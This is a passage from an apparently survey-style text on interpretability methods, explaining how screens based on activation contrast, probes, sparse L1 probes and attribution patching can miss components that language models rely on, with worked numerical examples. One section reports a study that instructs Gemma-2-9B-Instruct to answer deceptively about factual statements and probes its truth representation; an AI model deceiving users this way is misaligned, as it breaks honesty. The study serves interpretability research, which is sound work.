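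Class entropy probably does badly because it ignores how often a neuron is active overall. A neuron that is active on 0.6% of angry speech and 0.2% of sad or happy speech has the same class entropy as one that is active on 60% and 20%, but its contrast is 0.004 instead of 0.4. So a ranking by class entropy can fill up with neurons that are rarely active, and ablating them changes little.

The frequency result for Audio Flamingo 3 shows what contrast can miss. The model's normal accuracy was about 54%, so a loss of 35 points removed most of its ability to do the task. The neurons responsible must be active very often, and they matter about equally for every emotion. If they are also active about equally often on every emotion, their contrast is close to zero and a contrast screen will not select them. They would then be false negatives for a researcher who wants to know which neurons the model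 needs to recognise anger, though not for one who wants to know how it tells anger from sadness.

The cutoff also excludes neurons that matter. When Zhao and colleagues ablated a larger share of the neurons, accuracy on the chosen emotion fell further, but so did accuracy on other emotions.

Their random control was fairly weak because it drew neurons from the whole model, while the emotion-sensitive neurons cluster in certain layers. Some of the same researchers used stricter controls in a later study of whether models judge a speaker to be cognitively impaired, *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They used contrast to choose 24 sets of neurons in five models, then compared each set with random sets that had the same number of neurons in every layer. Only seven of the 24 had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.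 They also compared the eight sets with the largest effects against neurons with similar activity levels, and six passed.

Ablating one of the sets that passed, in Kimi-Audio, changed the model's answer from healthy to impaired for 88% of the healthy speakers it had classified correctly, compared with 16% for random sets. Choosing neurons by high contrast can therefore find influential ones, but often doesn't. For the 17 sets that failed, the influential neurons may have low contrast, or there may be no small group that controls the decision.

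*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on image classifiers that reached a similar conclusion. Morcos and colleagues ablated individual units and found that a unit's selectivity for a class did not predict how much it contributed to performance on new images.

### Neurons that act through normalisation

In the worked example, ablating neuron A changed nothing because no later component used the direction it wrote to. But the example left out normalisation. Before a transformer converts the final vector into logits, it rescales the vector, usually with LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a fixed scale and shift. Anything that makes the vector longer therefore shrinks everything else in it.

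Some neurons in the last layer work this way. Katz and Belinkov noticed them in 2023, and Gurnee and colleagues independently found them again and named them entropy neurons, because they change the entropy (the spread) of the model's output probabilities. The name has nothing to do with the activation entropy score. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, then worked out the mechanism. Here it is with invented numbers:

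1. The rest of the final vector has length 3 and would give three tokens logits of 4, 2 and 0. The top token would have a probability of 87%.
2. The entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4, at right angles to the rest. The output matrix maps this direction almost to zero, so the neuron adds almost nothing to any logit.
3. The combined vector has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². LayerNorm therefore divides by a number 5/3 times as large as before.
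4. The part of the vector that determines the logits shrinks to 3/5 of its former size, and the logits become 2.4, 1.2 and 0.
5. The tokens keep their order, but the probability of the top token falls to 72%.

This neuron's direct effect on the output is close to zero for every token, so a screen based on direct effect would rank it near the bottom. Stolfo and colleagues point out that standard direct-effect analysis would have missed the mechanism. HONES would probably miss it too, since it starts from the same projection onto the vocabulary.

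Surprisingly, GPT-2 Small's output matrix almost ignores some directions, even though it converts a vector with only 768 dimensions into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues broke the matrix down into 768 perpendicular directions and measured how strongly it acts on each. The strength drops sharply to almost zero at around the 755th. The output vectors of the entropy neurons lie almost entirely in the remaining dozen or so directions.

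To check that the neurons act through LayerNorm, they ablated each one twice by replacing its activation with its average, first letting LayerNorm recompute its divisor and then keeping the divisor at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the change in loss was about the same both times. For six entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They also found neurons of this kind in four other model families, including LLaMA2 7B.

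Entropy neurons seem to stop the model from being too confident. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and held individual entropy neurons at their normal activation during the second copy. Removing the extra activity of one neuron in GPT-2 Small this way lowered the entropy of the output by up to 70%, which means the model became much more certain. Disabling three induction heads brought the neuron's activation close to its level in the first copy. Induction heads therefore affect confidence through this neuron, and a direct-effect score for the heads would leave that out.

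Whether these neurons count as false negatives depends on what the researcher measures. Ablating them changes the loss but rarely changes the most likely token, so a study of accuracy could reasonably leave them out. A study of confidence would miss a large part of the mechanism without them.

A screen that measures only the effect on the right answer can also miss neurons that directly affect the output. Stolfo and colleagues found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of that token's frequency. Because their influence is spread across the vocabulary, these neurons may change one token's logit only slightly even when they noticeably change the output probabilities.

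### Testing the mechanism by removing LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work by changing LayerNorm's divisor, they should stop working in a model where the divisor is constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made such models from GPT-2. They replaced the divisors with constants one at a time and trained the model a little more after each replacement so it could adjust. As a control, they gave another copy the same amount of extra training but kept LayerNorm.

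They then ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium. In the original model, ablating any of the three increased the loss. The increase was smaller in the control, so the extra training alone weakened these neurons. In the model without LayerNorm, the increase disappeared. That model was also more confident, with the average entropy of its output falling from 2.86 to 2.53. These results strongly support the mechanism, although the neurons may not matter much to overall performance. Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by only about 0.1 on a filtered set of varied text, and the extra training may have helped other components compensate.

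Baroni and colleagues also measured how much LayerNorm distorts direct output effects in general. They compared the usual estimate of a component's direct effect, which treats LayerNorm's divisor as fixed, with the exact change in the logits when they subtracted the component's output and recomputed the divisor. For the attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average size of the exact effect. Without LayerNorm, the error was zero. The errors were not consistently proportional to the exact effects, so they could change the ranking of heads as well as the size of their scores. They don't report how many heads would cross a typical cutoff.

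### Finding entropy neurons with a different screen

Researchers first noticed entropy neurons because their output vectors were unusually long (that is, they had a large weight norm). Training usually penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps a long output vector is probably doing something useful. Stolfo and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small for neurons that combined a long output vector with a nearly uniform effect on all the logits. Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities that softmax produces. Researchers would normally discard a neuron with a small direct effect, but the combination of a small effect and a long output vector made these neurons worth investigating.

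In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for these neurons in more models and tested whether the neurons affect which answer a model gives. Their prompts contradict what the model has learned, for example by stating that Paris is the capital of Italy and then asking which country Paris is the capital of. The model can copy "Italy" from the prompt, answer "France" from memory, or give another answer.

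Ablating 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, less than 0.2% of the last layer, switched the model to the copied answer on 2.5% of the prompts where it had given some other answer, compared with 0.3% for random sets of the same size. Only 0.4% of the answers from memory switched to it, compared with 0.2% for random sets. The total number of switches in Phi-1.5 was in the top 1% of the random results, but in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B it was only a little above the 90th percentile. The neurons do seem to suppress copying, but the effect is small. Shrinking all the logits equally can't explain it, since that leaves the top token in place. The neurons may write a little outside the ignored directions, or the fixed shift in LayerNorm may matter more when everything else shrinks.

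Tighidet and colleagues chose their neurons without using weight norm. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons with the most uniform effect on the logits, and with most of their output in the ignored directions, had relatively short output vectors. A researcher who searched for long output vectors, which had revealed entropy neurons in GPT-2, would have missed these neurons.

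## What is missed when components are chosen by what a probe can read from them?

A strongly active neuron may be unrelated to the behaviour under study, so many researchers look for components that carry the relevant information. To find them, they train a probe on the network's activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. The network doesn't change while the probe learns, and the training doesn't depend on what later layers do with the information.

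### Training a probe and screening with it

For a property with two values, such as true and false, the usual procedure is:

1. Run the model on labelled examples and store the activation vector h at one layer.
2. Fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy on examples left out of its training.

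Researchers choose a layer by training a probe at every layer and taking the layer where the probe is most accurate. They often choose neurons by the size of their weights in w. For a direction, they take w itself or the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and they can then ablate that direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along it.

Choosing components with a probe can go wrong in two ways. The probe may read information that the model never uses, or it may miss information that the model uses in a form the probe can't read. Ablation can expose the first error, but the useless candidates still push other components off a short list. The second error directly excludes components that the model uses.

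### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe's accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the network represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They also trained probes on a control task, in which every distinct word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents.

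Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble natural language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. Researchers still use control tasks but adapt them to the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often,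 so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

A control task can't show whether the model uses what the probe reads. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for such use in BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

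| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time, yet removing that information did no harm. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal, although six is a small sample for such a test.

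"Unused" here means unused at the last layer when the word itself is visible in the input. One suggested explanation is that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%.

### Information that the probe can't read

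Elazar and colleagues also assume that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the information. This is true only if the probe is powerful enough and has access to everything the model combines. Suppose one attention head encodes whether the subject of a sentence is plural, another encodes whether the verb is plural, and a later neuron computes whether they agree. If half the subjects and half the verbs are plural, independently of each other, a probe for agreement on either head alone will be right only 50% of the time. Both heads would rank last by probe accuracy, yet ablating either one would reduce the model's accuracy on agreement to chance. Even with both heads' outputs, a linear probe could get at most three of the four combinations right.

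It isn't clear how often models contain information that linear probes can't read. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that adding a hidden layer to the probe improved accuracy by at most about 0.75 percentage points on formal tasks such as parity (whether a count is odd or even). But that comparison covers the layers where the information becomes readable, so it is weaker evidence about layers where a linear probe fails.

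The same paper argues that ablating a single direction doesn't test whether a model needs the information. On a task involving nested brackets, ablating one direction was not enough in the early layers of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. A researcher who removed only w and saw little change might discard a layer that the screen had correctly chosen, a false negative at the verification stage.

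A probe is also limited to the property its labels define, while the model's output may depend on something else. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which learned features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the next token. They then ablated the features found in only one group. For a toxicity probe in Gemma-2-2B, ablating the probe-only features cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next token. Ablating the token-only features changed the token every time but left the score at 101.8.

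A screen based on the toxicity probe would therefore have ranked the token-only features low. They are false negatives only if the researcher wants to explain the model's output. For example, after a report that quotes an insult, the next word might be "removed", and the features that produce it may have little to do with toxicity.

The separation was also less clean for truthfulness. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the probe-only features changed the token in 25% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, ablating them had no measurable effect on the token or the probe's score, even though they had been selected for the probe.

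### Which features of a truth probe affect the answer?

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Decodability is Not Causality*, for a behaviour closer to what the probe reads. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements as "True" or "False". A probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

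They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. Each feature i has an activation fᵢ and a fixed direction dᵢ, and its contribution to the probe's score is:

contribution of feature i = fᵢ × (w · dᵢ)

One ranking of the features used only the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction matches the probe's. Another used a gradient score, which estimates how sensitive the choice between "True" and "False" is to each feature. The rankings shared two features in their top 16 and 12 in their top 100.

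They then ablated sets of 16 features. The "shared" set contained features that ranked high on both lists, and another set took each feature's activation into account as well as its direction. The shift in the probe's score is a relative measure:

| Features ablated | Answers changed | Shift in probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by direction and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
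| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient score | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The shared features changed twice as many answers as the features closest to the probe's direction, but affected the probe much less. Since the top-100 lists had only 12 features in common, at least four of the 16 shared features must have been missing from at least one list. A researcher who tested only the 16 features closest to the probe's direction would probably have missed most of the shared set.

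However, the most effective set of features also came from the probe. Ranking by direction alone ignores how active a feature is. In an invented example, a feature with w · dᵢ = 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with w · dᵢ = 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5, yet ranking by direction puts the first feature higher. When Tiwari and colleagues included activation in the ranking, 16 features had almost as much effect as removing the probe's whole direction, which changed 18.1% of the answers.

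These results are therefore weaker evidence against probes than the paper's title suggests. They show that one common way of ranking features from a probe works poorly at one layer of one model. Nobody has measured the recall of the better ranking.

### Equally readable, but not equally useful

Removing a direction that a probe reads well may have no selective effect. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models trained on both images and text use image-related directions to solve problems written only in words. They computed each direction by subtracting the average activation for images from the average for text. They compared navigation problems, which ask whether a series of steps leads back to the start, with problems about logical expressions.

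In two of the models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, a probe given the full activation could tell the two kinds of problem apart almost perfectly at every layer tested, partly because the problems use different words, such as "left" and "right" or "and" and "or". When accuracy is this high at every layer, a researcher can't use it to choose between layers.

Zhang and colleagues then trained probes that could read only the position along the image-related direction. In Chameleon-7B, this probe was 100% accurate at layer 5. Removing the direction there lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on logic by 5.6. In BAGEL, which has separate pathways for understanding and generating images, a probe using the direction from the understanding pathway was 72.9% accurate, clearly better than with random directions. But removing that direction did not lower accuracy on navigation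 more than on logic.

To rule out differences in vocabulary, they also trained full probes on navigation problems alone, where the task was to tell whether the route ended ahead of or behind the start. Accuracy was 84.2% in Chameleon-7B and 82.5% in BAGEL, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. The spatial information was thus about equally readable in both models, but only one had a direction in the tested pathway whose removal selectively damaged spatial reasoning.

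BAGEL may still use this information. Removing 16 directions from the understanding pathway lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and by 32.3 on control tasks. The directions may matter for both, and a test for selective damage would then reject them. A direction from BAGEL's generation pathway did pass the test, with 16.8 points more damage to spatial tasks than to controls.

The first tests on the larger Chameleon-30B gave a clear false negative, missing a direction that the model relies on heavily. Zhang and colleagues first computed the direction from the model's stored token vectors or from artificial token sequences, and removing it had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. They then recomputed it from real images processed in the model's normal way. Removing the new direction in the middle layers did 33.2 points more damage to navigation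 than to logic.

### Ranking neurons and heads by what they represent

When researchers rank neurons with a probe, they often check the ranking by training a probe on the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this check can be misleading because a strong probe can perform well even when the ranking is bad. They compared two probes on 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In some cases, one probe did better with its neurons in random or even reversed order than the other did with its own best ranking.

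They also changed the activations of the top neurons and measured the effect on the model's predictions. Ranking neurons by the difference between class averages found neurons that the model used more than those found by either probe-based ranking, although it was not the best ranking for probing. The rankings overlapped more than expected by chance, so the neurons a probe can read and the neurons the model uses are partly the same.

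Kadir and colleagues ran a similar comparison inside the heads they had selected for retrieving network records. They treated each dimension of a head's output as a neuron and ranked the neurons in two ways. First, they ablated each neuron and measured the damage to retrieval. Second, they calculated each neuron's information gain by sorting its activations into eight bins and measuring how much knowing the bin reduced uncertainty about whether the prompt was a retrieval question or an ordinary one.

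The two rankings have the same top neuron in only one of the five models. In three others, the top neurons differ but are in the same head, and in the fifth they are in different heads. Even the agreement on heads is partly automatic, because in Qwen3-8B, one of those three models, only one head had survived the earlier selection.

In that model, the neuron with the largest causal effect identified retrieval prompts with an AUROC of only 0.665, about the same as random neurons from the same head (0.633 on average). The whole head reached 1.000. Nothing about that neuron's readability would have been a reason to choose it. But the comparison covers only the top neuron in each ranking, from one run per model. If several neurons carry nearly the same signal, small differences could decide which comes first, and the rest of the two rankings might still agree fairly well.

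Some researchers compare a component's activity with human brain activity instead of training a probe. Like a probe, this comparison measures what the component represents without changing the model. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, used sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. For every pair of eight such patterns, they measured how much an attention head's outputs differed and how much people's electrical brain responses (EEG) differed. A head got a high brain score if the pairs that differed most in its outputs also differed most in the EEG responses.

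They removed heads in order of brain score and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing random heads. They did the same with two other rankings. One measured how consistently a head represented the abstract pattern across different wordings and formats, and the other was the causal score for function vector heads. Averaged over 17 models, the largest losses beyond random removal were:

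- 42.6 percentage points for heads ranked by causal score, after removing 12.5% of all heads
- 20.7 points for heads ranked by pattern representation, after removing 19.5%
- 12.8 points for heads ranked by brain score, after removing 24.5%

Of the three groups, removing the brain-ranked heads did the least damage, though it still did more than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. The correlation between brain scores and causal scores averaged only 0.017, so a brain-based screen would have been almost useless for finding the heads with the largest effects. As in Yin and Steinhardt's comparison, the causal score had an advantage because it came from the same kind of task as the ablations.

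In Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues also removed 130 heads that attended mainly to repeated items. The model's accuracy fell by 5.5 points, but a probe could still identify the pattern from later heads with 100% accuracy. A researcher who looked only at the probe's accuracy would have concluded that the 130 heads made no difference.

### Why a sparse probe drops correlated neurons

A sparse probe chooses neurons as part of its training. It has a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, and researchers treat the neurons with non-zero weights as the candidates. The usual choice is an L1 penalty, which charges for the total size of the weights:

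quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + ...)

A larger λ leaves fewer neurons. Suppose neuron 1 gives good predictions with a weight of 3, and neuron 2's activation is always 95% of neuron 1's. The probe makes the same predictions whenever w₁ + 0.95w₂ = 3, so only the penalty decides between them:

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | L1 penalty: sum of sizes | L2 penalty: sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
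| 3, 0 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| 0, 3.16 | 3.16 | 9.97 |
| 1.58, 1.50 | 3.08 | 4.73 |

The L1 penalty is lowest when neuron 1 gets all the weight, so neuron 2 gets zero even though it carries the same information. Neuron 2 could be the one that later layers use. With real data, the difference between two such neurons may be mostly noise, so a new sample of prompts can reverse the choice.

An L2 penalty, which grows with the squared weights, keeps both neurons but splits the weight between them. This creates another kind of false negative. If 30 neurons carry the same signal, each gets about a thirtieth of the weight and may rank below a less useful neuron that has no near-copies.

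Tiwari and colleagues also trained another truth probe with penalties of different strengths. Its accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but its top 30 features under the strongest penalty had an overlap of only 0.07 with those of the unpenalised probe (the number of features on both lists, divided by the number on either). They left this probe out of their main analysis for that reason.

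### Re-examining the hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that a very small set of neurons, found with an L1 probe, could predict when a language model would hallucinate and also influenced its behaviour. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma 4B, using three sets of factual questions.

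The researchers asked the model each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. For each answer, they measured how much every neuron contributed to its layer's output. Gemma has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each, so the probe had 348,160 input features. It selected nine, eight and four of them on the three question sets.

Prediction worked in both models, so the original finding that a few neurons can help detect hallucinations was replicated. In Gemma, the AUROC was 0.974 on biomedical questions (BioASQ) and 0.811 on trivia (TriviaQA), but a weak 0.628 on questions from web searches (NQ-Open).

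Cavus and colleagues then tested whether the probe had found the only neurons that carry this signal. For the trivia questions they used a separate run that selected ten neurons, which made 22 selections across the three sets:

| Questions | Selected neurons | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resampled runs | Also selected by L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
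| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had at least one close substitute that the probe had dropped. The overlap figures come from redrawing the training examples at random, repeating the selection, and dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. If two sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.45 means they share about 62% of their neurons, and 0.69 means about 82%. So the selection is far from random, but a good part of the list depends on which examples the researcher used.

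The low agreement with L2 is harder to interpret, since L2 can itself rank the members of a large correlated group too low. The correlations would also be more informative with a baseline, because most of the 348,160 neurons may have a partner correlated above 0.7, whether or not they are related to hallucination.

The results across question sets are better evidence that the probes dropped useful neurons. The probes trained on web questions and on biomedical questions had no neurons in common, yet the web-question probe predicted hallucinations on biomedical questions with an AUROC of 0.809. Different neurons must therefore carry overlapping information, and each probe included only some of them.

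The causal evidence is modest. Suppressing the nine selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop from the intact model. But suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, more than half as large a drop, and the significance test did not compare the two conditions. In MedGemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%, while suppressing random neurons raised it to 50.4%.

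Suppressing neurons that cause hallucinations should, if anything, raise accuracy, but accuracy fell. One possible explanation is that the probe also keeps neurons whose activity predicts correct answers. Another is that the intervention damaged the model's general abilities, a possibility Cavus and colleagues didn't test. They propose ablating the correlated neurons that the probe left out as a control, but they haven't run that experiment. It would show most directly whether those neurons are false negatives or merely correlated with the cause.

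### When a probe finds what the model uses

Probes do sometimes lead to components with large effects, such as the image-related direction in Chameleon-7B.

*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found similar agreement for a group of directions. The researchers asked language models to find paths through small tree diagrams, and trained probes to read how deep each point was in the tree and how far apart two points were. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, removing the directions the probes used lowered accuracy about as much as removing the same number of directions along which the model's activations varied most across its written reasoning. On mathematical word problems, removing the distance probe's directions from a chat model of the same size lowered the score by 33.8 points, compared with 6.2 for random directions. In the reasoning model, the drops were 5.5 and 2.8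 points.

Removing the directions with the most variation at the tree positions themselves, however, did more damage than removing these. Dawes and colleagues had also limited their probes to the ten directions with the most variation in the activations. When they allowed more, the probes became more accurate, but ablating the directions the probes found had less effect on the model's performance. Choosing the number of directions by probe accuracy would therefore have made the screen worse at finding what the model uses.

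## When do gradient estimates rank an important component too low?

Unlike attention weights, activation sizes and probe scores, a gradient takes into account what later layers do with a component's output. The gradient of the loss with respect to an activation is the rate at which the loss changes when the activation changes slightly and every later layer recomputes. A gradient screen can therefore find a component that has no direct effect on the output, including a neuron that acts only through LayerNorm. But patching usually changes an activation by a large amount, and the rate of change at the starting point can poorly predict the effect of a large change.

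### How attribution patching works

Suppose a component's activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on the contrasting one. Attribution patching estimates how much the loss L would change if a researcher patched in a′. It uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line starting at a:

L(a′) ≈ L(a) + (a′ − a) · (gradient of L at a)

Subtracting L(a) from both sides leaves the estimated effect:

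estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (gradient of L at a)

If a neuron's activation is 1 on the original prompt and 3 on the contrasting one, and the gradient is 0.2, the estimated effect is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. For an attention head, whose activation is a vector, the multiplication is a dot product. The whole procedure for one prompt pair is:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store every activation a′.
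2. Run it on the original prompt, store every activation a, and compute the loss.
3. Run one backward pass from the loss. The chain rule gives the gradients in each layer from those in the layer after it, so a single pass produces the gradient for every component.
4. For each component, subtract a from a′ and multiply by the gradient.

Attribution patching can get the sizes of the effects badly wrong and still rank the components correctly. False negatives come from errors that are much larger for some components than for others. In the earlier example with Barcelona and Beijing, the probability of "Spain" fell from 90% to 30% and the loss rose by 1.10. If "Spain" and "China" are the only plausible answers, the gap between their logits must have fallen by 3.04. At a probability of 90%, however, the loss rises by only 0.1 for each unit the gap falls, so the estimate is 0.30 instead of 1.10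 even if the component's effect on the logits is perfectly linear. The same factor of 0.1 applies to every component on this prompt, so the components that hurt the answer when patched stay in the same order.

Gradient estimates can't distinguish important components from unimportant ones when the measure of behaviour has a gradient of zero for all of them. This happens with KL divergence, which some researchers use to measure how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. KL divergence is zero for the original run and can't be negative, so the original run is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero and every component therefore gets an estimate of zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided this problem by using task-specific measures, such as the difference between two logits.

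Patching a component may raise the loss on some prompt pairs and lower it on others, so positive and negative estimates can nearly cancel out when averaged. Kramár and colleagues make this less likely by taking the absolute value of each estimate before averaging.

### Saturation

Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons a component with a large effect can get a small estimate. One is saturation, where the original activation feeds into a flat part of a nonlinear function. For example, the softmax in an attention head is flat when one position has almost all the weight.

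If the patch changes only one key, the attention weight on that position is sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the query-key score relative to the other positions. Suppose s is 6 on the original prompt and 0 after patching:

- The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of 0.498.
- The slope of the sigmoid at s = 6 is 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a change of 6 × 0.0025, or 0.015.

The estimate is only 3% of the true change. If saturation in a later layer caused an error that large in the astronomy study, the gradient screen could have missed a second important head.

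The direction of the patch affects the gradient's error. If s starts at 0 and rises to 6, the slope at the start is 0.25 and the gradient predicts a change of 1.5, three times the true value. An exact test can correct this overestimate. Patching in the restoring direction isn't necessarily safer, though, because other parts of the network may be saturated on the contrasting prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that their improved method did notably worse in that direction on one task, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

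MLP neurons can saturate too, since common activation functions are nearly flat for strongly negative inputs. A neuron that is inactive on the original prompt but active on the contrasting one may therefore get an estimate near zero. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the activations a and a′ after the activation function instead of before it. The patch is the same either way, but the estimate no longer treats the activation function as a straight line.

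### Cancellation

A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects may have opposite signs. Suppose patching a neuron raises the loss by 10 through its direct path, while a later layer responds in a way that lowers it by 9. The true total is 1. If attribution patching gets the direct effect right but overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is:

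10 − 9.9 = 0.1

If a component's true effect is 10 − 9 = 1, overestimating the second part by 10% gives 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a 90% error in the total. Underestimating it by 10% gives 10 − 8.1 = 1.9, almost twice the true effect, which would not cause a miss. Cancellation therefore makes an estimate unstable, but it produces a false negative only when the errors happen to bring the total close to zero.

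### The repairs in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues proposed a repair for each problem and named the combined method AtP*. For saturation, they stop treating the softmax as a straight line. To score a query, they combine its contrasting value with the original keys and recompute the attention weights exactly. They then apply the gradient to the weights instead of the query:

estimated effect = sum over positions of (new weight − old weight) × (gradient of L with respect to that weight)

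In the example with s, this repair uses the true change of 0.498 instead of 0.015. A similar repair corrects the estimates for keys. Recomputing the attention weights for all the keys and queries takes less computation than two more forward passes. But the repair applies only to the softmax in the head that the query or key belongs to. If patching a component affects a saturated head several layers later, the estimate still uses the slope of that later head's softmax.

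To reduce cancellation, they drop gradients layer by layer. For each layer in turn, they set the gradient through that layer's output to zero and recompute every component's estimate. If the dropped layer carries the indirect effect, only the direct effect remains and the two can no longer cancel. They add up the absolute values of these estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. (Dropping a component's own layer always gives zero, so that layer doesn't count.)

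Suppose the neuron with effects of 10 and −9.9 is in a model with 36 layers, and its whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 10. Dropping the neuron's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 34 gives 0.1. The new score is (10 + 34 × 0.1) / 35, or 0.38. It is still well below the true effect of 1, but it is almost four times the original estimate and could be enough to make the neuron a candidate. The method needs an extra backward pass for every layer, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results.

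### How many components did the estimates miss?

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured true effects by activation patching and plotted each component's true rank against its estimated rank. On the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, plain attribution patching ranked many important keys and queries in Pythia-12B far too low. Many of these had attention weights that changed a lot when patched, as expected from saturation. Recomputing the softmax fixed most of the misses among attention components, and dropping gradients gave a smaller further improvement.

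For neurons, dropping gradients greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives. The paper gives the ratio of direct to total effect for three of them. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with 10 in the worked example, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects were cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths.

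The AtP* paper also measured how much testing it takes to find all of the K most important components by working down the estimated ranking. A single important component ranked too low can greatly increase the amount of testing, because the researcher has to test everything ranked above it. When only 90% of the important components had to be found, the amount of testing AtP* required was much closer to the ideal. The paper concluded that the remaining false negatives were a small minority of the components. This is reassuring for a researcher who wants to find most of a mechanism, but less so for one who needs to rule out any other large cause, so the paper adds a statistical bound on the effects that AtP* may have missed.

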